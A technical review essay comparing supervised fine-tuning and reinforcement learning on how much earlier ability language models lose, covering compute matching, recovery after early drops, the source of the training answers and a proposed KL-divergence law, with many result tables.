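The number of operations is only a rough guide to how long a run takes. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and the processor has to read the weights from memory for each token. During training, the processor can handle all the tokens of an answer at once. Generation is a quarter of GRPO's operations in the example above, but it would usually take more than a quarter of the running time.

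The rule of thumb works fairly well for SDFT. The student generates an answer (2 operations per weight and token), the teacher processes it (2), and the student trains on it (6). With one answer per prompt and answers as long as the demonstrations, that comes to 1.7 times the arithmetic of SFT. Joshi and colleagues estimate that SDFT took 1.9 times as much compute as SFT, averaged over their 7B and 14B models.

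They report that a full SDFT run, including testing, takes only 1.3 times as much compute as an SFT run, because both methods need the same testing afterwards. These two ratios imply that testing took about twice as much compute as SFT training. SDFT's extra training compute therefore matters less to a developer who follows their advice and tests older abilities after every run. But their SDFT sweep had twice as many settings, so at 1.3 times the compute per run it took 2.6 times as much compute as the SFT sweep. The whole study took about 3,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia B200 chips.

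Comparisons described as equal often ignore such differences. *iSDFT* (2026), which proposes a variant of SDFT, trains every method for four epochs at the same learning rate and calls this the same training budget. The variant also runs each answer through a frozen copy of the starting model. By the rule of thumb, SDFT takes 1.7 times as much arithmetic per epoch as SFT, and the variant takes twice as much as SFT.

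In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) measured the hours taken by GRPO and by SFT on self-generated answers, and tested which abilities the models kept. They wanted to make reasoning models refuse harmful requests without getting worse at mathematics and science. They put an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful prompt, had a frozen copy of the model write the answers, and kept those that a safety classifier accepted. They then trained the model on these answers by SFT, with the instruction removed from the prompts. They also trained the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, by GRPO and by on-policy self-distillation, in which the model with the refusal instruction teaches the model without it.

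The safety score below averages the rates of harmful answers on three tests and of needless refusals on a fourth, so lower is better. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on four benchmarks. The run in the last SFT row adds a penalty that keeps answers to harmless prompts close to those of the starting model.

| Training | Hours, including generation | Safety score (lower is better) | Reasoning |
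|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.2 | 45.0 |
| SFT on self-generated answers | 3.05 | 29.7 | 44.0 |
| The same, with a penalty | 3.45 | 26.4 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 21.3 | 37.0 | 45.7 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.2 | 28.9 | 45.7 |

Plain SFT took a seventh of GRPO's time and made the model safer, but reasoning fell by 1 point, whereas it rose slightly under GRPO. With the penalty, SFT nearly matched GRPO on reasoning, and it was still safer and six times faster. Generating the answers took only 0.45 hours of the SFT total because the model did it once, before training. This is strong evidence that SFT can achieve similar results in much less time, although it comes from one very small model. The GRPO model might have been safer with a different reward or more tuning.

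The self-distillation run took about 14 times as long to train as plain SFT, whereas Joshi and colleagues put SDFT's training compute at 1.9 times that of SFT. The two methods are similar, so most of the difference probably comes from answer length and how efficiently the software generates answers. It therefore isn't safe to apply a ratio from one set-up to another.

### When older abilities fall and then recover

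A short SFT run can give a badly wrong picture of a longer one, as Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. This is a problem for comparisons that stop both methods after an epoch or two. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base by SFT on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions from a larger model. Training ran for eight epochs, or 640 steps, with a batch size of 256 and a peak learning rate of 0.00005. The table gives average accuracy over three runs with different seeds. The last column is the average change from the starting model on the four tests outside mathematics.

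| Step | Maths (MATH500) | Coding | Science | Knowledge | Following instructions | Change outside maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 61.8 | 64.2 | – |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 40.8 | 35.6 | −21.0 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 | 45.4 | −2.9 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 71.5 | 58.2 | +3.1 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 72.8 | 61.7 | +7.3 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 73.6 | 65.9 | +11.9 |
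| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 68.4 | +13.8 |

After 40 steps, the model had gained 10 points in maths and lost 19 in following instructions, which looks like forgetting. By the end of training, it had gained 17.5 points in maths and 4 in following instructions, so measuring only at step 40 would have greatly overstated the harm.

Some of the early drop probably came from answers that never ended, rather than from lost knowledge. The starting model used about 1,000 tokens per science question. This rose to 23,300 after 20 steps, with a limit of 32,768, and fell to 9,000 by the end. The model seems to have learned to match the length of the worked solutions before it learned to reason with them. In one geometry problem, the model at step 40 repeatedly wrote that its approach was hopeless but continued with it until it ran out of tokens.

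This early drop can occur without a high learning rate. Warm-up lasted 64 steps, so the learning rate had risen to only about 0.000016 by step 20, the worst checkpoint in the table.

Recovery isn't guaranteed, though. When Ren and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-weight model on the same data, it ended below its starting scores in maths, coding and science. An 8-billion-weight Granite model improved greatly in maths, but its score for following instructions fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and recovered only to 42.3%. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality led to little or no recovery, even in the 14B model. Training on long worked solutions also made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Training for sixteen epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.0001 eventually lowered scores on most tests, including maths.

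The experiment also started from models without instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to behave as an assistant. Much of the later improvement may therefore come from the models learning to reason in general. The improvement doesn't show that an assistant would regain behaviour that developers had trained into it.

Even so, the early drop could help explain the most striking result in *RL's Razor*, where SFT sharply lowered scores on older benchmarks even when it improved maths only slightly. Those SFT runs lasted one or two epochs and used solutions by DeepSeek R1. When Ren and colleagues replaced their own solutions with ones by R1, they saw the same drop and recovery. Some of the SFT runs in *RL's Razor* may therefore have ended when scores on older benchmarks were near their lowest. But the model had only 3 billion weights, so it might not have recovered much with more training.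 A few eight-epoch SFT runs on that model would show whether it recovers.

### Does longer training help or hurt?

Joshi and colleagues found that a third epoch at a low learning rate slightly increased the task gain but hardly changed retention. They also found that catastrophic forgetting begins early in training, and concluded that overtraining isn't its main cause and that fewer epochs wouldn't prevent it.

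Both groups found that forgetting comes early, but they differ on whether it lasts. Joshi and colleagues saw it when they trained a model on tool use after chemistry. The two epochs of tool use took about 253 steps, with 4,046 examples and a batch size of 32. In the other study, the 14B model was still below its starting score for following instructions at step 160 but had passed it by step 320. The tool-use run may have ended too soon for a recovery, or the model may not have recovered even with more training. That run also used demonstrations of tool calls instead of long reasoning and started from an assistant model, so the two results don't contradict each other.

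Ren and colleagues also showed how little the number of steps says about a run. They trained the 14B model under three schedules, each with 640 steps:

| Different examples | Batch size | Epochs | Examples processed | Maths | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 256 | 8 | 163,840 | 95.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| 2,560 | 32 | 8 | 20,480 | 94.9 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,480 | 32 | 1 | 20,480 | 92.9 | 46.8 | 59.8 |

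The starting model scored 64.2% on instruction following, so the same number of steps led to a gain of 4.7 points under the first schedule and a loss of 4.4 under the third. The second and third schedules processed the same number of examples, so they used about the same amount of training compute. Yet the run that trained eight times on a small set of solutions scored 13 points higher in science than the run that trained once on a large set. Repetition seems to help a lot with long worked solutions. A rule that allows each method one pass over the prompts would therefore put SFT at a disadvantage here.

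In very short runs, a lower learning rate can cause more forgetting than a higher one, the reverse of the usual effect. One epoch at a learning rate of 0.00005 lowered the model's instruction-following score from 64.2% to 54.3%, while one epoch at 0.00001 lowered it to 40.5%. The model also learned less at the lower rate, scoring 82.2% in maths compared with 90.5% at the higher rate. A second epoch at the lower rate raised its maths score to 88.9%, but its instruction-following score only to 41.6%.

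Run length probably explains why the retuned MMLU run on the 8B Llama model used the same low learning rate without forgetting. That run had about 1,500 updates, while one epoch here had 80. With so few small updates, training here probably stopped in the middle of the early drop. A low learning rate protects older abilities only if the run is long enough for the model to learn the task properly, and long reasoning takes more learning than short answers.

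### SFT and GRPO with equal steps

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on the 14B model. Both methods used the same maths problems and limit on answer length, a batch size of 256 and 640 updates. They ran GRPO twice, once rewarding correct formatting only when the answer was right, and once rewarding it regardless.

| Training | Maths | Coding | Science | Knowledge | Following instructions |
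|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| SFT | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| GRPO, format reward if right | 86.6 | 44.0 | 51.2 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| GRPO, format reward always | 86.0 | 43.1 | 49.3 | 69.4 | 69.7 |

SFT improved the model's maths score by about twice as much as GRPO, and neither method lowered its score on any of these tests. So RL had no advantage in retention at an equal number of updates. Ren and colleagues point out that this doesn't show SFT is better in general, because they didn't match the number of generated tokens or the total arithmetic. SFT also used solutions written by a 32-billion-weight reasoning model, and the comparison doesn't count that model's compute. GRPO may also have needed more updates, since its maths score was far below the one the model reached with SFT.

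### Why gain and compute rarely match together

Each method has its own curve of task gain against compute, so matching a run of each on one of these quantities usually leaves them unequal on the other. The runs match on both only where the curves cross, and a study can't arrange for that to happen at a useful level of gain.

The invented results below show how much the choice can matter. They cover one SFT run and one RL run, with compute measured in SFT epochs.

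| Cost so far | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 40 | 21 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| 85 | 21 | 9 | 20 | 1 |

At a task gain of 12, RL forgets 5 points less than SFT. At a gain of 20, it forgets 1 point less but uses more than ten times as much compute. When compute is matched at 8, SFT has gained four times as much as RL and forgotten 2 points more. When compute is matched at 85, RL forgets 8 points less at nearly the same gain, but only because SFT training continued long after the gain had stopped rising.

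Equal cost should therefore mean that each method has the same spending limit but need not reach it. A developer with a budget of 85 would stop SFT after 8 epochs and use the rest to try other learning rates, buy better demonstrations or test the model more thoroughly.

The right match depends on the question:

- Matching gain shows which method does less damage when a developer needs a certain level of skill and can afford either method.
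- Matching total cost shows which method gives the better model for the money. It is the most useful match for a developer with a limited budget, provided that it includes tuning and the teacher's answers.
- Matching prompts shows which method makes better use of scarce questions.
- Matching update steps can help researchers study how individual updates change a model, but few developers have a reason to care about the number of steps.

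Training both methods until they stop improving would avoid having to choose whether to match steps, epochs or compute, but it is rarely practical. Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image classifier partly because training a large language model with RL until it stops improving takes too much compute.

### Following the whole run

Researchers can save checkpoints throughout each run, test them on the new task and the older ones, and record the compute used up to each checkpoint. Readers can then compare the methods at whatever task gain or amount of compute matters to them, instead of relying on a single match. They can also see whether older abilities were still falling, had levelled off or were recovering when training stopped, which the final scores can't show.

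*iSDFT* includes part of such a record. It trains a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on tool use, then 300 on chemistry, testing both skills every ten steps. Between the switch to chemistry and the end of training, accuracy on tool use fell by 2.0 points with the new method and by 2.1 with ordinary SDFT. However, the paper plots accuracy against steps, and each step takes more compute with the new method.

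A checkpoint from a long run isn't quite the same as a finished short run, because many schedules lower the learning rate towards the end. This made only a modest difference in the maths experiment. After the first of eight epochs, the 14B model scored 90.6% in maths and 58.2% for following instructions, compared with 90.5% and 54.3% after a separate one-epoch run. Researchers who want to recommend a short run should still train one to the end.

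Testing takes the most compute. By Joshi and colleagues' figures, one full round of tests uses about twice as much compute as an SFT run, so testing ten checkpoints would use about twenty times as much as the training. Testing most checkpoints on three well-chosen benchmarks, and only a few on the full set, would use much less. The checkpoints should be closest together near the start, since the 14B model lost 21 points and regained most of them within its first 40 steps.

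## The source of the training answers and the distance moved from the starting model

RL trains a model on its own answers, while SFT usually trains it on another model's, even when the two are matched on task gain and compute. This difference may explain why RL forgets less, but so may RL's use of wrong answers, advantages or a drift penalty. To find out which matters more, researchers have built training methods that combine some of these features and leave out others.

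### Four training objectives

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the 3B Qwen model on chemistry questions with four methods:

| Who writes the answers | Trains on right answers only | Trains on right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples fresh answers at every step and trains on the correct ones. SimPO trains on pairs of answers from other models, a right one $y^+$ and a wrong one $y^-$, with the loss

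$$-\log \sigma\left(\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - 1\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is 1.31 when the two answers are equally probable, and 0.13 when the log-probability of the right one is higher by 3.

1–0 Reinforce had much the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. So the trade-off depended on the source of the answers, and training on wrong answers made little difference to it.

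However, the two on-policy methods are more alike than they appear in the table. A model's probabilities add up to 1, so making right answers more probable also makes wrong ones less probable. When the answers come from the current model, subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, reduces the noise in the updates but leaves their average direction unchanged. 1–0 Reinforce therefore isn't a real test of RL without wrong answers. Comparing SFT with SimPO is more informative, although SimPO also has a different kind of loss.

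### How fresh the answers need to be

Chen and colleagues tested how recent a model's own answers have to be to protect its older abilities. In Self-SFT, the starting model writes all the answers before training, and SFT uses the correct ones. Self-SFT did not protect older abilities. After training on MMLU, the 1B Llama model lost 34.6 points under Self-SFT, 28.9 under SFT on a larger model's answers, and 0.3 under GRPO.

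In Iterative-SFT, the model generates new training answers at the start of each epoch. Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen models this way until they were about as accurate on the new task as the SFT models, and found little or no forgetting. They also ran SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run, which produced slightly smaller task gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO. A developer may therefore get most of RL's retention by generating new answers once per epoch, which takes less compute than sampling at every step.

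Fresh answers don't always reduce forgetting. In the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, a high learning rate caused heavy forgetting whichever model generated the answers, perhaps because the student was learning a larger model's preferences even when it generated the text itself. SFT on another model's answers can also cause very little forgetting at a lower learning rate, as in the retuned Llama runs. The source of the answers is therefore one of several influences on forgetting, and its effect probably depends on the learning rate.

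### The same SFT settings with different answers

A cleaner test keeps SFT and its settings fixed and changes only the training answers. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, did this with two Qwen models that accept images. They cut each photograph into nine pieces, shuffled them, and trained the models to give the correct order. Neither model could solve any of the 100 test puzzles before training.

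They ran GRPO for 27,360 steps and SFT on three sets of answers: the solutions alone, solutions with reasoning by GPT-4o, and correct answers with reasoning by the GRPO-trained model. The table gives the 7B model's results in percent.

| Training | Steps | Puzzles | Locating objects (RefCOCO) | Reading documents (DocVQA) | Not inventing objects (POPE) | College-level questions (MMMU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
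| None | – | 0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 51.3 |
| GRPO | 27,360 | 75 | 89.4 | 94.4 | 86.0 | 50.0 |
| SFT, bare solutions | 400 | 80 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 16.3 | 22.4 |
| SFT, GPT-4o's reasoning | 4,100 | 78 | 52.5 | 92.1 | 74.1 | 46.1 |
| SFT, GRPO model's reasoning | 3,000 | 81 | 81.4 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 48.8 |

SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning lowered the RefCOCO score by 37.5 points, while SFT on the GRPO model's reasoning lowered it by 8.6. GRPO itself lowered it by only 0.6, so the source of the reasoning explains much of the gap but not all of it. The learning rate may explain some of the rest, since it was ten times higher for SFT (0.00001) than for GRPO (0.000001).

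GPT-4o's reasoning might have been worse as well as less familiar to the student. GPT-4o can't solve these puzzles, so Zhang and colleagues gave it the solution and had it write reasoning to match. But a further experiment suggests that the quality of the reasoning wasn't decisive. They stopped GRPO after one epoch, when the model still solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles, and attached the correct solutions to its reasoning. This reasoning was in the model's own words, but it can rarely have led to the right solution. SFT on the combined text still worked about as well as SFT on the fully trained model's answers, for both learning and retention.

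The pattern was even clearer in a text-only experiment on mathematics with Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Training | New maths problems | Older maths (MATH-500) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 66.6 | 80.6 |
| GRPO | 49.3 | 64.8 | 80.5 |
| SFT, GPT-4o's reasoning | 45.0 | 57.2 | 64.4 |
| SFT, GRPO model's reasoning | 53.4 | 66.4 | 80.0 |

SFT on the GRPO model's answers learned more than GRPO and kept the older abilities about equally well. This is strong evidence that the training answers can matter more than the algorithm. But an RL run produced those answers, so the result doesn't make RL unnecessary.

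### Why familiar answers might do less harm

Zhang and colleagues used perplexity to measure how familiar each set of answers was to the starting model. Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 1.11 if it gives every token 0.9. GPT-4o's reasoning had a higher perplexity than the GRPO model's.

They link perplexity to forgetting through a property of gradient steps. One SFT step on a text $u$, at learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights by $\eta\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u)$. For a small step, the log-probability of another text $v$ changes by approximately

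$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(v) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u)$$

Swapping $u$ and $v$ gives the same result, so learning $u$ helps or harms $v$ as much as learning $v$ would help or harm $u$. If learning the older abilities made certain puzzle answers more likely, training on those answers should help the older abilities.

This argument is plausible but incomplete, because an answer can be familiar from training unrelated to the ability at risk, and the formula describes only a single small step. Zhang and colleagues also estimated how strongly each set of answers interfered with older knowledge. On the 3B model, GPT-4o's reasoning generally interfered less by this measure than the GRPO model's, yet it caused more forgetting. They attribute this to the higher perplexity of GPT-4o's reasoning, so the strength of interference alone can't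 predict forgetting.

### When the teacher doesn't suit the student

If familiarity matters, the same demonstrations should harm some models more than others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues used SFT to train two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-32B. Gemma 3 12B got worse in every area they tested outside mathematics. Qwen3-14B-Base also forgot broadly, but it improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, and even beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

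Cheng and colleagues think the Qwen student did better because its teacher came from the same family. They support this with a mathematical model in which answering means choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. In this model, RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT strengthens only those the teacher used. RL can also cause forgetting if the strategies it strengthens don't work on an older task. In their experiments, RL on the same mathematics problems moved the Qwen and Gemma models in opposite directions on many other tests.

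The comparison doesn't isolate the fit between teacher and student, though. The Gemma model was a finished assistant, unlike the Qwen model, so it had more trained behaviour to lose. Both SFT runs also used a learning rate of 0.00005, which may have been too high for one model and not the other, and lasted only about 117 updates. Ren and colleagues found that the same Qwen model was still below its starting score for following instructions after 160 updates. Training both students on solutions by a Gemma teacher would test the explanation better.

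### Forgetting caused by wording alone

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simple classifier, correct demonstrations can cause forgetting just because the teacher prefers certain wordings. The classifier has two meanings to choose from, each with several equally correct wordings, such as "4" and "four". It scores every wording and outputs the one with the highest score.

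Suppose that on an old prompt, both wordings of the right meaning score 1.0 and both wordings of the wrong meaning score 0.4. The classifier then learns a new task by SFT from a teacher with a strong preference for one wording of the second meaning. The old prompt's scores might change like this:

| | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right meaning, before | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
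| Wrong meaning, before | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Right meaning, after | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Wrong meaning, after | 1.3 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

The averages haven't changed, but the highest-scoring wording now has the wrong meaning. RL avoids this because it rewards all wordings of the right meaning equally. If the classifier initially gives equal scores to wordings with the same meaning, exact RL updates keep those scores equal.

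The proof assumes a classifier that starts out perfect on the old task and has no such preference. It also assumes that the new task's average prompt vector is nonzero and that the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other. Under these conditions, SFT temporarily causes errors on both tasks. If training continues with small enough steps, both error rates fall back to zero. Older abilities similarly recovered in some of Ren and colleagues' long SFT runs.

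Liang and colleagues also simulated training on eight tasks in a row. With updates averaged over 10,000 prompts, RL forgot nothing, while SFT forgot at every learning rate they tried. This gap disappeared when the teacher used all wordings equally. With only 25 prompts per task and one prompt per update, RL forgot too, but less than SFT. These results establish a possible cause of forgetting, but they come from a linear classifier with one-token answers, so they don't show how large the effect is in a language model.

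### A rival explanation based on advantages

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, offer a different explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on seven visual question-answering tasks in sequence. The average drop from a task's best score to its final score was 10.4 points under SFT and 2.3 under GRPO. They first attributed the difference to GRPO's updates scaling with reward variance, which they argued makes the updates gentler on older tasks.

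Lai and colleagues put the idea more simply in their 2026 revision. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt whose sampled answers all earn the same reward, while SFT updates the model on every demonstration, even for questions it already answers correctly. They describe this explanation as empirically motivated, not proved. Their main test of it tracks accuracy on easy and hard prompts during training and doesn't measure forgetting.

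Chen and colleagues tested the role of advantages with REINFORCE, which uses the raw reward of 1 or 0:

| Model | New task | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
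| | Countdown | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that advantages mainly affect how much the model learns. But REINFORCE, which doesn't use them, often learned so much less that its low forgetting is hard to interpret. The fairest comparison is Llama on IFEval, where the gains are similar. REINFORCE forgot more than twice as much as GRPO there, but far less than the 27.8 points that SFT lost. So even without advantages, RL can retain much more than SFT, although advantages may still help retention.

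These results are stronger evidence against the specific formula than against the idea behind it. Once a model answers a prompt correctly every time, REINFORCE's updates also average out to zero, while SFT keeps moving the model towards the demonstration's wording. Training on the model's own answers and updating only where there is something to learn may largely be the same property.

On-policy data don't guarantee retention. Lai and colleagues also tried ReMax, an RL algorithm that compares each sampled answer with the model's single most likely answer. When the model reasoned before answering, ReMax lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 12.1 points. SFT lowered it by 16.9 points, and GRPO raised it by 0.8.

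Both groups found that GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model isn't the main reason it forgets less. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing the penalty made little difference, except with Llama models on IFEval. In the visual tasks, final average accuracy was 59.5% without the penalty and 60.0% with it. Without the penalty, however, training became unstable and needed several restarts, and the model's POPE score with reasoning fell from 86.6% before training to 74.2%.

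Lai and colleagues' comparison has some of the same weaknesses as earlier ones. They used one learning rate for SFT and a tenth of that rate for RL. SFT also reached a much higher score than GRPO on the medical image task PathVQA (62.2% against 41.3%), so the runs weren't matched on gain.

### Forgetting and KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far a model's answers have moved from those of the starting model, whichever method moved them. They measure this distance by KL divergence on the new task's prompts:

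$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\left[\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

$\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model. If the proposed law holds, developers could predict forgetting without testing the trained model on any older task.

The best evidence comes from the small image classifier trained to label digits as odd or even. Any label of the right parity counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. RL rewarded all of these equally. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another chose randomly between 0 and 4 for even digits, and between 1 and 5 for odd ones.

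When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the runs from all these methods fell on one curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2$ = 0.96). KL divergence in the opposite direction, with the trained model first, gave an $R^2$ of 0.93. Measures of change in the weights reached at most 0.58, and measures of change in the network's activations at most 0.55.

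The fit was weaker in the language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy explains the difference.

### SFT with the closest correct labels

If distance determines forgetting, SFT should cause less forgetting than RL when its labels keep the model as close as possible to where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate such labels for the digit task. These oracle labels give the correct options the same relative probabilities as the starting model does.

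Suppose that, for an even digit, the starting model assigns a probability of 0.18 to each of the five even labels and 0.02 to each of the five odd labels. The table compares three ways to become perfectly accurate. It uses KL divergence with the trained model first, because the other direction is infinite when the trained model assigns zero probability to an odd label.

| Labels for SFT | Probabilities after perfect training | KL divergence |
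|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.2 for each even label | 0.11 |
| 0 or 4 at random | 0.5 for 0, 0.5 for 4 | 1.02 |
| Always 0 | 1 for 0 | 1.71 |

SFT on the oracle labels kept more accuracy on the old task than RL did when both were equally accurate on the new one. SFT on labels from an RL-trained classifier matched that classifier on both tasks, within noise. In this small setting, RL's advantage came from the solution it reached, and SFT could reach an equally good or better one with the right labels.

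For language models, the natural counterpart to the oracle is to sample answers from the starting model and keep the correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this gives, of all distributions that are always correct, the one closest to the starting model. Self-SFT trains on a sample from that distribution, yet the 1B Llama model forgot 34.6 points after training on MMLU. The KL divergence was 39.3, compared with 4.1 under GRPO, so the model moved a long way even though its target was nearby. Self-SFT had at most five answers per question, and at a high learning rate the model may have learned their exact wording too strongly, so training settings matter even when the answers are good.

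### Why RL might stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why RL ends up close to the starting model. It treats each round of RL as two steps:

$$q_t = \arg\min_{q \in P^*} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_t), \qquad \pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current model, $P^*$ is the set of all distributions that give only correct answers, and $\Pi$ is the set of distributions the model can represent. The first step removes the wrong answers from the model's current distribution and rescales the rest. The second finds the representable model closest to the result. Under the theorem's assumptions, repeating these steps leads to

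$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

the perfectly accurate model closest to the start.

Suppose the starting model solves the earlier primes problem with a running total 45% of the time, by pairing numbers 29% of the time and with a table 1% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 25%. The closest model that is always right uses the three correct methods in the same proportions to one another, and its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.29. The divergence is 0.80 for a model that always uses a running total, and 4.61 for one that always uses a table, perhaps because its SFT teacher did.

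The theorem assumes a finite set of answers and a reward of 1 or 0. The distributions the model can represent must form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet this condition. The model must also be able to reach perfect accuracy, and the second step must be exact or have errors with a finite sum. The model must give every answer a nonzero probability, but it must also be able to give wrong answers zero probability. These two conditions conflict if taken literally, so the result makes sense only as a limit that training approaches.

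Ordinary RL takes small gradient steps instead of completing the second step, which can change the outcome. In the strategy model by Cheng and colleagues, RL without a penalty for drifting collapses onto the correct strategies that were most probable at the start. In the primes example, it would end up using the running total every time, with a KL divergence of 0.80 from the starting model instead of the minimum of 0.29. That is still much closer than the table-only model, so RL may tend towards nearby solutions without finding the nearest. The theorem also uses KL divergence with the trained model first, while the proposed law puts the starting model first.

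### Evidence against the KL law

Chen and colleagues checked the law on their own models, using 100 test examples to estimate each KL divergence. These are the results for the two smaller models:

| Model | New task | Self-SFT: KL | Drop | SFT: KL | Drop | GRPO: KL | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| | MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
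| | Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| | MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| | Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO had the lowest KL divergence and the least forgetting in every row, as the law predicts. But in four of the six rows, the SFT variant with the higher KL divergence forgot less. Across all the results, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for only 27% of the variation in forgetting.

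The absolute values are even harder to compare between tasks. GRPO moved the Llama model by 70.6 on Countdown without any average forgetting, while Self-SFT moved the Qwen model by only 3.0 on MMLU and caused 14 points of forgetting. This may be partly because KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so longer answers can give larger values. The law may hold better within one task than across several, but the reversals between Self-SFT and SFT show that it isn't exact even there.

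Rojas Nunez and colleagues' study of attention heads seems to contradict the law more directly. Their RL model kept more of its older abilities than the SFT model, despite a larger KL divergence from the starting model. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads important to the starting model, compared with 52% under SFT. The researchers suggest that preserving these internal components may matter more than keeping the outputs similar.

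However, this result doesn't test the law, because they measured KL divergence on the older tasks and the law concerns divergence on the new one. It does show that similar outputs on older tasks don't guarantee retention. Their RL model also learned the new task less well, so some of its better retention may reflect less learning.

On-policy training can also cause forgetting when the new task is far from what the model already does. In the simulation with bell curves, RL began to cause forgetting when Chen and colleagues moved the new task further from the model's starting point.

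### Whether to match runs on KL divergence

KL divergence from the starting model predicts forgetting fairly well in some settings. If RL forgets less because it moves less, comparing RL and SFT runs that moved the same distance removes the advantage under study. In the digit experiment, RL clearly forgot less than SFT at the same accuracy on the new task. Runs with the same KL divergence forgot about equally, so a comparison matched on distance would have found no benefit from RL.

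Suppose that at a gain of 20 points, an RL run has a KL divergence of 0.2 and a drop of 1 point, while an SFT run has a KL divergence of 0.9 and a drop of 6 points. To match the RL run's KL divergence, a researcher picks an SFT run that stopped at 0.2, with a gain of 7 points and a drop of 1. The two methods then seem to forget equally, but a developer who needs a gain of 20 points would still lose 5 more points with SFT than with RL.

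Matching runs on KL divergence tests whether distance from the starting model explains why SFT forgets more than RL. If SFT still forgets more at the same distance and gain, distance can't be the whole reason. A developer choosing a training method should compare forgetting at the gain they need and let the distance differ. Researchers can allow both comparisons if they report every run's KL divergence, task gain and forgetting, and state which model comes first in the divergence and which prompts they used to measure it.

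## Which benchmarks count as forgetting

Nobody can test everything a language model can do, so every figure for forgetting is an average over a few benchmarks that the researchers picked. The groups in this dispute picked different ones, which affects the size of the measured drop and sometimes which method seems to forget less.

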